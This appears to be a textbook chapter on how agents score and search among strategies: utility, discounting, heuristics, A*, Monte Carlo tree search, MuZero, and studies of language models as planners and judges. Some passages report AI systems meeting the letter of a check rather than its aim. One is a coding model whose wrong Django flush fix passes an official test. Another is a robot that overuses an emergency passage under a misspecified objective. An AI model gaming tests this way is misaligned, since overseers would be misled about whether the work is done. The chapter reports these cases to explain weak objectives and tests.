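The simplest objective is a goal state. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard problem for a planning program as the states, actions and transitions introduced earlier, plus a starting state, some goal states and a cost function. A **satisficing** planner accepts any plan that ends in a goal state, so it rates the two-move northern route, the three-move southern route and a tour of the whole hospital that finishes in ward 4 as equally good. The goal-driven robot picked the northern route earlier only because it also counted moves, which adds a cost to the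 goal.

A reward for each step allows finer comparisons, including between strategies that only partly succeed or never end. The usual way to add up the rewards is the **discounted return**:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is the same discount as in Q-learning. With −1 per move, +10 for a delivery and γ = 0.9, the northern route scores −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and the southern route scores −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. Without discounting they scored 8 and 7, so the discount lowers the slower southern route's score more.

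Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a job has no end. A patrol robot that earns one point per step forever has an infinite total at γ = 1, but a total of 10 at γ = 0.9. However, discounting can make distant results count for very little. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points fifty steps away adds only half a point to the score. At γ = 0.99 it adds about 61, so the designer of an agent for long jobs has to set γ close to 1.

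A **utility function** assigns a number to a whole outcome, and that number needn't be the sum of scores for each step. For example, if a treatment comes in two packages that are useless separately, delivering both could have a utility of 100 and delivering only one could have a utility of 0.

A **hard constraint**, such as "never enter the operating theatre", rules out strategies that violate it before scoring starts. It doesn't rank the strategies that remain.

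An instruction in words can express all of these at once, but vaguely. "Get this to ward 4 quickly and try not to wake anyone" makes it clear that speed and quiet are both good, but not how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid waking one patient. Either an engineer sets that trade-off in advance, or a language model sets it when it compares the routes, perhaps differently each time.

### Expected utility

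The expected utility of a strategy, which an agent needs when results are uncertain, has this formula:

EU(strategy) = Σ P(outcome | strategy) × U(outcome)

Suppose the robot moves to a larger building with three routes from the pharmacy to the ward. A delivery adds 100 points, each minute of travel subtracts 2 points, and a failed trip takes as long as a successful one.

| Route | Minutes | Chance of success | Expected utility |
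|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 | 80% | 80 − 8 = 72 |
| Lift | 6 | 95% | 95 − 12 = 83 |
| Emergency passage | 3 | 99% | 99 − 6 = 93 |

The emergency passage scores highest. The hospital wants to keep it clear for emergencies, but the objective doesn't include this, so the robot would use the passage for every delivery. If the designer subtracts 30 points for using the passage, its score drops to 63 and the lift scores highest. Any penalty above 10 points would have the same effect.

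The robot chooses the lift when a delivery is worth 100 points, but above 600 points the passage scores higher. If someone marks a package as urgent and raises its value to 1,000, the passage scores 990 − 6 − 30 = 954 and the lift scores 950 − 12 = 938, so the robot goes back to the passage. A hard constraint would keep the robot out of the passage whatever the delivery was worth, even if the other two routes were closed and a patient urgently needed the medicine.

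The ranking also depends on the time penalty. Above 7.5 points per minute, the main corridor scores higher than the lift, even though one in five corridor trips fails. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter, so doubling all of them or adding 50 to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged.

In this scheme, a goal state alone has a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected utility is the chance of success. An agent with this objective can rank the lift against the main corridor, but it has no basis for choosing between two routes that both work 95% of the time.

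Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, distinguish finding a way to reach a goal from weighing alternatives by probability and payoff. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who can keep that seat for a certain payoff of 200 or run for the Senate, where winning is worth 300 and losing is worth 100. Running is the better choice only if 300p + 100(1 − p) > 200, which means that p, the chance of winning, must be above one half. If Phil had only the goal of becoming a senator, with no payoffs to weigh, Phil would run at any odds. Phil could also retire but doesn't seriously consider it, so that option gets no payoff and the calculation can't select it.

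### Scoring unfinished strategies

An agent can rarely work through every strategy to its end before it has to act, so it scores an unfinished strategy by adding the rewards and penalties from the steps so far to an estimate of those from the remaining steps.

In classical planning, this estimate is a **heuristic**, a function that takes a state and returns a guess at the remaining cost of reaching the goal, or infinity if the goal appears unreachable. The hospital robot could use the straight-line distance to the ward. This is quick to compute but ignores walls, so a robot in a dead end next to the ward appears to have nearly arrived. With a perfect heuristic, the robot could always step to the neighbouring place with the best score. But a perfect heuristic usually takes too much computation, since it requires finding the lowest cost of reaching the goal from every state.

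Reinforcement learning uses a **value function**, which estimates the reward still to come. As Chen and colleagues point out, this is the same idea with the sign reversed, since a cost is a negative reward. The value of a state under the best possible policy satisfies the **Bellman equation**:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The term in brackets is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*. For each action *a*, the sum adds up this term over all the states that might follow, weighting each by its probability T. The value of *s* is the total for the best action.

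A program can start with a rough guess for every state and repeatedly replace each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. Each replacement is called a **backup**. Suppose the robot is in a lift lobby, where it can wait for the lift or take a ramp. Either choice takes one minute and loses the robot 2 points, and γ = 1. The current estimates are 90 for the lift, 84 for the ramp and 80 for the lobby. If the robot waits, the lift arrives within the minute with probability 0.7, and otherwise the robot is still in the lobby.

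- Waiting: 0.7 × (−2 + 90) + 0.3 × (−2 + 80) = 61.6 + 23.4 = 85
- Ramp: −2 + 84 = 82

Waiting is better, so the lobby's value rises from 80 to 85. The next backup uses 85 in place of 80 and gives 86.5, and further backups bring the value to about 87.1, where it stops changing. Backups for states that lead to the lobby then use the new value.

This calculation needs the 0.7, so it needs a world model. The Q-learning update doesn't, because it uses what happened on one actual move and averages out luck over many repetitions. When there are too many states for a table, engineers train a neural network to output the value instead. AlphaZero's network does this for board positions, and its search program (the subject of the next section) uses these values to decide which moves to examine further.

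### Language models as scorers

A task such as "find out why the payroll program crashes, and fix it" has no equivalent of straight-line distance for estimating how far the agent is from a solution, and an agent seldom gets enough practice at one such task to learn that task's values from scratch. Developers of language-model agents therefore use four other kinds of scorer.

| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
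|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or voting prompt | The task, the steps so far and a few candidate next steps | A number or label for each candidate, or a vote for one | Extra model calls at every choice |
| Reward model | The task and a record of an attempt | A score for the whole attempt or for each step | Labelled examples for training, then a model call for each attempt or step |
| Judge with a rubric | A record of an attempt and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Writing the criteria, and a long input for each attempt |
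| Test or validator | A program or a plan | Pass or fail | Writing the tests, but little computing |

**Ratings and votes.** Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, has a language model propose several next steps and then evaluate them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with the puzzle of combining 4, 9, 10 and 13 by arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes three first steps and labels each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which should be labeled "sure" because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The step 10 + 13 = 23 leaves 4, 9 and 23, which can't make 24, so the program should drop that branch. In the voting version, the model sees the candidates together and picks the best one. The program repeats this several times and counts the votes.

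The same method works for plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses one prompt to have the model propose exactly three candidates, each one to three actions long. It uses a second prompt to get a score from 0 to 10 for each candidate, based on whether its actions are likely to be valid and whether it makes progress towards the goal. Each unfinished plan therefore takes two calls per round, so ten rounds with three unfinished plans take 60 calls, compared with one call to write out the whole plan at once.

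These scores are unreliable. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes overconfidence as a well-documented fault, in which models give high scores to mediocre or invented reasoning. To correct for this, its method asks the model to judge only how much the latest step helped, then adds that change to the previous score. If a step doesn't help, the program tries another branch. Language Agent Tree Search, a related method, averages the model's score with a second number that is higher for candidates the model proposes often. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025) warns that the resulting values can still be noisy, and that inconsistent scores may limit how far ahead the method can usefully plan.

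An **outcome reward model** scores a finished attempt. A **process reward model** scores each step, so it can also judge an unfinished attempt. Much of the early work on process reward models used mathematics, where a solver can usually go back and correct a bad line. Agents can take actions that can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models score the steps of agents that use tools in *AgentProcessBench*. They collected 1,000 records of agents doing web research, calling software functions and handling long conversations with users. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected it. The labellers agreed on 89.1% of steps.

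Fan and colleagues then had twenty language models label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first mistake (or the lack of one) in only 65.8% of records. The models they examined most closely gave too many positive labels and had particular trouble with neutral steps. Whether a web search is useful often depends on what the agent later does with the results.

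A scorer can help choose between attempts even if it misjudges some steps. The researchers took eight attempts at each question in a set from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, and compared several ways of picking one. A majority vote among the answers was right 49.1% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reached 56.6% by choosing the first attempt it judged successful, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. Adding step labels improved the choices of all five scorers tested, but two still did no better than the majority vote.

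DeepSeek scored 64.2% on this selection task, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview with minimal reasoning at 58.5%. This is surprising because on GAIA the same version of Gemini matched 73.8% of the human step labels, while DeepSeek matched only 60.2%. But all the selection results are whole multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions and the two scorers differed by three, which is too few to rank them.

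Using the step labels to rank attempts by their share of correct steps would reward giving up. Qwen3-4B, the smallest agent in the study, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled records raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) likewise found that general ability isn't enough without specialised training, although larger and more capable models score tool use better.

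**Judges with rubrics.** A rubric turns a broad instruction into items that a judge can check separately. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model broke 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which people then checked and corrected. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record of a whole attempt, which sometimes includes hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it reports which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

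At the judge's highest reasoning setting, its completion labels matched the human labels for 94.1% of subgoals. A second human reviewer's labels matched for 95.6%. Judging the whole set cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost 5 cents per task and matched the human labels for 91.2% of subgoals.

The judge was much worse at recognising progress and feasibility. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels, it scored 74.7 for progress and 61.9 for feasibility, while the second reviewer scored 94.1 and 91.6. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, for example because a menu option didn't exist. The judge did so in only 5.1% of cases, and in 9.7% with its reasoning switched off, so reasoning made it more optimistic. This is a serious weakness in a scorer for planning, because an agent choosing what to do next needs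 to know which subgoals are possible before it tries them.

Other tests of judges also gave mixed results. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge matched human verdicts on 96% of 941 decisions, and disagreed with the human about as often as it disagreed with a second run of itself. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the work among specialised judges for criteria such as plan quality, tool choice and efficiency. Together these judges caught 95% of the errors that people had marked in a set of research-agent records, compared with 54.8% for a single general judge. This measure ignores false alarms, so a judge that objected to everything would score 100%. The specialised judges' average agreement with human scores was 73.1%.

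Choosing among many candidates is harder than judging one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking the one sound attempt from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing a sound attempt with a single flawed one. The drop was largest when judges compared long records of what the agents did. Part of the drop arises because a larger group requires more correct comparisons. A judge that is right 90% of the time about each pair, with independent errors, would rank the sound attempt above all of five rivals only 59% of the time.

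Selecting among candidates can still improve results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), choosing the response a judge preferred out of 4 gained 7.8 points over taking a single response, and choosing from 40 gained 17.2. But the best candidate also improves as the pool grows, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a widening gap between that candidate and the model's pick. The section on why the highest-scoring strategy can be the wrong one explains the errors that come from choosing the top score.

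Most of these measurements apply to finished attempts. An agent can choose among them only if it can try several times and discard the failures. That works for a computer program in a sealed test environment, but a hospital robot can't deliver the same medicine eight times and choose the best result.

**Tests and validators.** Running a test or validator is the most trustworthy check when one is available. A plan validator starts from the initial state, confirms that the conditions for each action hold, applies the action's effects and checks whether the goal holds at the end. The result is exactly right for the world model, but not necessarily for the actual hospital. Code can be checked in a similar way with a set of tests, though the results are only as reliable as the tests themselves.

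In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of 731 programming tasks with tests. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers found 34.1% broken. Some tests rejected correct programs because they demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete programs. In 9.4% of all tasks, tests that checked too little were the problem the engineers picked most often. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) cites an earlier case in which UTBoost, a tool that generates extra tests, found 345 incorrect program changes that had passed the tests of two older versions of the benchmark.

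*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces how a wrong fix can pass the official test. The task came from Django, a system for building websites. Programs often hold text back before outputting it, and a "flush" command forces it out at once. In one part of Django, this command did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, then checks whether the underlying output ever received a flush.

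The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B left the flush command broken and made every write trigger a flush instead. The test passed because the underlying output did receive a flush. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush by itself, nothing reached the output. The change also caused a crash for outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command properly. Both repairs passed the official test, so an agent that used it as its scorer would have no reason to prefer the correct one.

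### Scores at the time of choice and preferences from training

An agent can also act as if it preferred some outcomes without scoring alternatives when it chooses. The comparison happened earlier, during training or in the programmer's design, and its result is built into the policy.

Chen and colleagues compared the two arrangements directly. For each of ten kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, they had language models write value functions and policies in Python. A value function scores states for a search program to use, while a policy takes a state and returns an action without any search. Each approach then had 30 minutes to solve each of 900 new problems, many far larger than the examples.

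| | Scoring with search | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 900 | 397 | 563 |
| Kinds of problem solved completely, out of 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Kinds of problem with no solutions at all | 0 | 2 |

The policies solved more problems than LAMA, a leading conventional planner, which solved 557. If a policy contained the right method for a kind of problem, it solved every example quickly; otherwise it had few other ways to find a solution. Some of the policies' plans were also very inefficient. On some package deliveries, a policy's plan cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the policy took random, unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones. Plans found with value functions cost about as much as those of conventional planners. Chen and colleagues solved the most problems, 630, by testing on small examples first and then deciding for each kind of problem whether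 to use the policy alone or add search.

The two arrangements respond differently when the objective changes, as in the example where the medicine had to go to ward 7. If the designer adds the 30-point penalty for using the emergency passage, an agent that calculates expected utility takes the lift on its next trip, while a policy trained before that keeps using the passage until someone retrains it.

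Most language-model agents combine the two. Developers train the model using outcome scores, judges and tests, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the trained model may also write out and compare options while it works. This written comparison may not determine what the model does. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined this in a board game by extracting the tree of possible moves from a model's written reasoning and testing which scoring rule best predicted the move it chose. One rule carried values back from the deepest positions in the tree, as a proper planner would. Another, which the study calls myopic, scored only the positions one move ahead. The study concluded that the models' planning was myopic, because the longer lines of play they wrote out had little effect on the moves they chose.

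## Predicting outcomes and searching among strategies

An agent that can take any of ten actions at each step has one million possible strategies six steps long. If predicting and scoring each one takes a millisecond, evaluating them all takes about 17 minutes. At twelve steps there are a trillion strategies, and evaluating them all would take about 32 years. A planner therefore has to find a good strategy without evaluating most of the others. It can drop a partial strategy if another reaches the same state with a better score so far, and it can use heuristics or value estimates to decide which strategies to explore first.

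### Classical planning problems

A search program has to be able to calculate what each action does. Classical planning makes this easy by assuming that the planner knows the whole state and that every action has exactly one possible result. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give the usual form, which goes back to STRIPS. A state is the set of facts that are true at the moment, and a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects that add or delete facts, and a cost. For the hospital robot, one action might look like this:

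- **Action:** move from *x* to *y*
- **Preconditions:** the robot is at *x*; a passage joins *x* and *y*; *y* is clear
- **Adds:** the robot is at *y*
- **Deletes:** the robot is at *x*
- **Cost:** 1

Facts that the action doesn't mention stay the same, so medicine on the robot stays there. The robot can't move directly from the pharmacy to ward 4 because no passage joins them, which violates the second precondition.

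Planners usually read such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file contains the actions, and another contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. Sending the robot to ward 7 requires changing only the second file.

Even small problems have many states. On the six-place floor, the robot can be in any of the six places, and a package can be in any of them or on the robot, so one package gives 6 × 7 = 42 states. Ten packages give 6 × 7¹⁰, or about 1.7 billion.

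### A* search

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the search method A* (pronounced "A star") in 1968. For each state *s* that it has reached, A* calculates

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here *g* is the lowest known cost of getting from the start to *s*, and *h* is a heuristic estimate of the cost from *s* to the goal. A* always continues from the state with the lowest *g* + *h*.

Suppose the robot works in another building, where three routes lead from the pharmacy to the ward:

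- the courtyard (3 minutes), then the ward (6 minutes)
- the corridor (2 minutes), the lobby (2 minutes), then the ward (3 minutes)
- the stores (4 minutes), then the ward (6 minutes)

The heuristic is the time that the robot would need to reach the ward in a straight line at full speed.

| Place examined | Cost so far | Estimated cost to go | Sum | Places found from here, with their sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
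| Pharmacy | 0 | 5 | 5 | Courtyard 3 + 2 = 5; corridor 2 + 4 = 6; stores 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Courtyard | 3 | 2 | 5 | Ward 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Corridor | 2 | 4 | 6 | Lobby 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Lobby | 4 | 2 | 6 | Ward 7 + 0 = 7, replacing 9 |
| Ward | 7 | 0 | 7 | Goal reached |

The courtyard looks best at first because it is close to the ward, and it gives the program a nine-minute route. The program keeps searching because the corridor's sum of 6 means a faster route may exist. It stops only when the ward itself has the lowest sum. It never searches beyond the stores, because any route that way would take at least nine minutes.

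A* always finds a lowest-cost plan, if any plan exists, when its heuristic is **admissible**, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. When A* selects the ward, with a sum of 7, every place still waiting has a sum of at least 7. With an admissible heuristic, a route's sum is never more than its actual time, so none of the remaining routes can take less than seven minutes. If the heuristic instead overestimated the time from the lobby to the ward as six minutes, the lobby's sum would be 10 and A* would return the nine-minute courtyard route.

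A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible too, but it gives no guidance, and in this example A* would examine the stores as well. Designers want estimates that are as high as possible without ever being too high. Pereira and colleagues use two conditions that together make a heuristic admissible. The estimate must be zero at every goal state, and for every action *a* that leads from *s* to *s′*,

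h(s) ≤ cost(a) + h(s′)

Over any plan, the estimate then falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since it ends at zero, it can't have started higher than that cost.

In LeanPlan, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics for thirteen kinds of planning problem and proofs that they meet these two conditions. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs. In one kind of problem, a lift takes passengers to their floors. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor, other than the current one, where the lift must stop. If one passenger is in the lift on floor 1, two more are waiting on floor 3, and all three want floor 5, the estimate is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is exactly the number of actions needed.

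Pereira and colleagues used these heuristics to find optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 test problems, with a limit of five minutes each. Scorpion, a leading planner for this task, solved 272. More than half of the lead came from one kind of problem, in which the new heuristic recognised states from which the goal could no longer be reached. Both programs solved less than a third of the problems, so guaranteed optimal plans are still hard to find. These plans are also guaranteed to be optimal only for the problem as described, and the description may be out of date.

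### Hierarchical planning

Hierarchical planning shortens the search by dividing the task into stages. The robot might first decide to collect the medicine, get to the right floor and deliver it, then work out the actions within each stage. With ten choices per step, a twelve-step strategy has a trillion possible versions. Splitting it into three separate four-step stages leaves 10,000 versions of each stage, or 30,000 in all.

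The saving depends on the stages not interfering with one another. If the robot decides to use the lift and later finds it out of service, it has to change the overall plan. The quickest way to finish one stage may also leave the robot badly placed for the next. In the common version based on task networks, people write the recipes for breaking tasks down, so the planner may miss a good strategy that no recipe covers.

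### Monte Carlo tree search

A* needs a useful heuristic, and its basic form assumes that each action has a known result. In Go, programmers struggled for decades to write a good evaluation of a board position. **Monte Carlo tree search** judges an action by simulating what might follow it, many times over. It builds a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are possible actions. As *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains, the program repeats four steps:

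1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, it follows promising branches until it reaches a state with an untried action.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the state that results from one such action to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there, it takes random actions until the task ends or it reaches a depth limit.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records the result at every state on the path back to the root.

The selection step must balance actions that have gone well against actions that the program has barely tried. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the most popular rule for this, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. The program picks the action *j* with the highest value of

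w_j / n_j + C √(ln n / n_j)

Here *w_j* is the number of successes after action *j*, *n_j* is the number of times the program has tried it, and *n* is the number of visits to the current state. The left-hand term is the success rate. The right-hand term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the action more often, and the constant *C* sets its size. Suppose the robot's program has run 100 simulations, with C = 1:

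| First move | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Lift | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Ramp | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

The program simulates the ramp next, even though it has the worst record, because ten tries are too few to judge it reliably. If the ramp then fails three times in a row, the program simulates the lift next. With C = 0.1, the program would choose the main corridor instead, and might never simulate the ramp enough to show that it was better. When time runs out, the program usually takes the action it has simulated most often.

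Random simulations work badly when success requires a long series of correct moves, since random play almost never finds one. The neural versions that *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews replace the simulation step with an evaluation of the new state. In AlphaZero, the network that estimates this value also guides which moves to try first.

### MuZero's learned world model

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it could calculate exactly what every move would do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that had to learn its own world model. MuZero has three learned parts:

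- One turns an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a **hidden state**, a set of numbers that stands for the situation.
- Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

To choose a move, MuZero converts the current observation into a hidden state and runs a tree search from it, using predicted hidden states instead of real positions. It then makes one real move, observes the result and searches again. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on Atari games, whose rules it had not been given.

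MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves accurately, so its hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or contain enough detail to redraw the screen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes such models from ones that predict future observations. A hospital robot that predicted its next camera image would have to get the floor tiles right, while one with a hidden state like MuZero's could leave them out. But engineers can't easily read a hidden state to check what is missing. If the robot's objective later changes to reporting cracked tiles, a model that left out the tiles may be useless.

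### How prediction errors grow

The rules of chess are as accurate after fifty moves as after one, but a learned model is usually a little wrong at each step, and every prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that it gets *n* steps in a row right is *pⁿ*:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
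|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

For quantities such as position, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. If each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by *k*, the total after *n* steps is

eₙ = ε (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 cm and k = 1, the predicted position is 20 cm off after 20 steps. With k = 1.2, it is 187 cm off, enough to put the robot in the wrong doorway. With k = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 cm. A value of k below 1 is realistic when something in the environment corrects errors, such as a wall the robot follows.

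Looking further ahead can therefore make a decision worse. A deep search depends heavily on the world model, while a shallow one depends on the value estimate at the point where it stops. Designers often limit the search depth and have the agent replan after each real observation, as MuZero does.

A prediction can also reach the correct final state through invalid steps. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven video-generating models to show how to solve puzzles, such as untangling ropes. Up to 35.2% of the videos ended in a correct final state, but none of the 1,890 videos passed every check on the steps in between. An agent that judged a strategy only by the last frame would approve moves it couldn't carry out.

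### How language models search

The simplest method is to have a language model write out a whole plan in one pass. The model may reason at length first, but no separate program tracks the state, so the model has to track details such as which door the robot has opened and what it is carrying. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) attributes this method's failures without feedback to accumulating errors.

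Accumulated errors only partly explain why plans fail. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, found that plans from the models they tested, which included Google's Gemma 4 26B, contained an average of 3.55 executable actions before the first error. The shortest correct plans averaged 9.47 actions. But 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule with their first action, before errors could build up. In those cases, the model must have got the starting state or the preconditions wrong.

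**Search over reasoning steps.** *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* tested Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes and scores its own next steps. A program kept the two best unfinished plans in each of six rounds. Compared with asking for a plan directly, this used 22 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and three of the four models solved fewer problems. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%.

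A likely reason is that Tree of Thoughts uses the same model to propose actions and to score them, so it can accept an impossible action. A* avoids this by calculating each new state from the rules. Asking GPT-4o to list four to ten subgoals before writing the plan, a simple form of hierarchical planning, raised its success to 75% but used about twice the tokens. However, the test had only 40 solvable problems, and none of these differences was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The experimenters also deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length by themselves, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

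Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Andy Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies Monte Carlo tree search to an agent that uses tools. The model proposes several actions, the program carries them out, and the model scores the results. The program passes these scores up the tree and uses them to choose where to continue. Because the program actually carries out the actions, the search doesn't rely on the model to predict their results. But the program has to be able to return to an earlier state before it tries another branch.

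When actions are hard to undo, an agent can use its language model to predict their results instead of trying them. WebDreamer, a 2024 method from Yu Gu and colleagues, does this for web pages. Before the agent clicks anything, the model describes what each candidate click would probably lead to and scores each predicted result. The agent then makes only the click with the highest score. On a shopping site, it could predict, without clicking "Buy now", that doing so might charge the customer's card. An agent could use the same approach to predict what a command would delete before running it.

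Zhu suggests this is possible because a language model's training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. That text doesn't include today's price or whether an item has sold out, though, and the model's errors grow with each simulated step, as they do in any learned model. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand simulations of ten steps each would require 10,000 model calls. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a proposal that needs fewer calls, in which the language model writes the code for a simulator once and a classical search program then runs it.

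The language model can also translate the problem and leave the search to a classical planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models turned a plain-language description into PDDL, corrected it using error reports, and passed it to a planner. On four sets of problems, GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% when it wrote the plans itself, and between 90% and 100% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% to 99% either way. The two models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. A planner helps most when the model is bad at planning but good at translating. If the translation is wrong, the planner will solve a different problem from the one described.

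### Can language models plan reliably?

Until 2025, most researchers in classical planning would have said that language models can't plan. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, some of which involve stacking up to five blocks. The models rarely produced valid plans, and they did even worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help programs that do.

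Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reached a different conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and added newer models in a 2026 version. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest block-stacking problem had 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

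To test whether the models depended on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Solved with normal names, out of 360 | Solved with scrambled names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
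| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This shows that at least one language model can write long valid plans, several of them more than 200 steps long. If errors were independent, a model would need a 99.65% chance of getting each step right to produce a correct 200-step plan half the time.

Gemini's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less secure because it depends on one domain. In Spanner, where a worker collects tools to tighten nuts, Gemini solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Without Spanner, Gemini would have solved 200 problems and Scorpion Maidu 204. Scorpion Maidu did better in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles (31 to 16), and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (22 to 15). Overall, the two solved a similar number of problems, but they were stronger in different domains.

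The result with scrambled names is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't just relying on familiar words. It could still recognise some of the puzzles from their structure, and its written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains. But it lost seven problems across those four domains and seven across the four it never identified, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

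Other models depend much more on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in block-stacking problems without changing the problems themselves. The tested model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and it never declined to answer.

Corrêa and colleagues report that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single scrambled problem.

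Language models also don't guarantee that a plan will be valid, or that they will find one if it exists. A validator can catch invalid plans but can't find missing ones. When a model fails to find a plan, one may still exist, whereas A* can prove that there is none by running out of states to examine. The older models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and nearly always tried to solve it in the rest.

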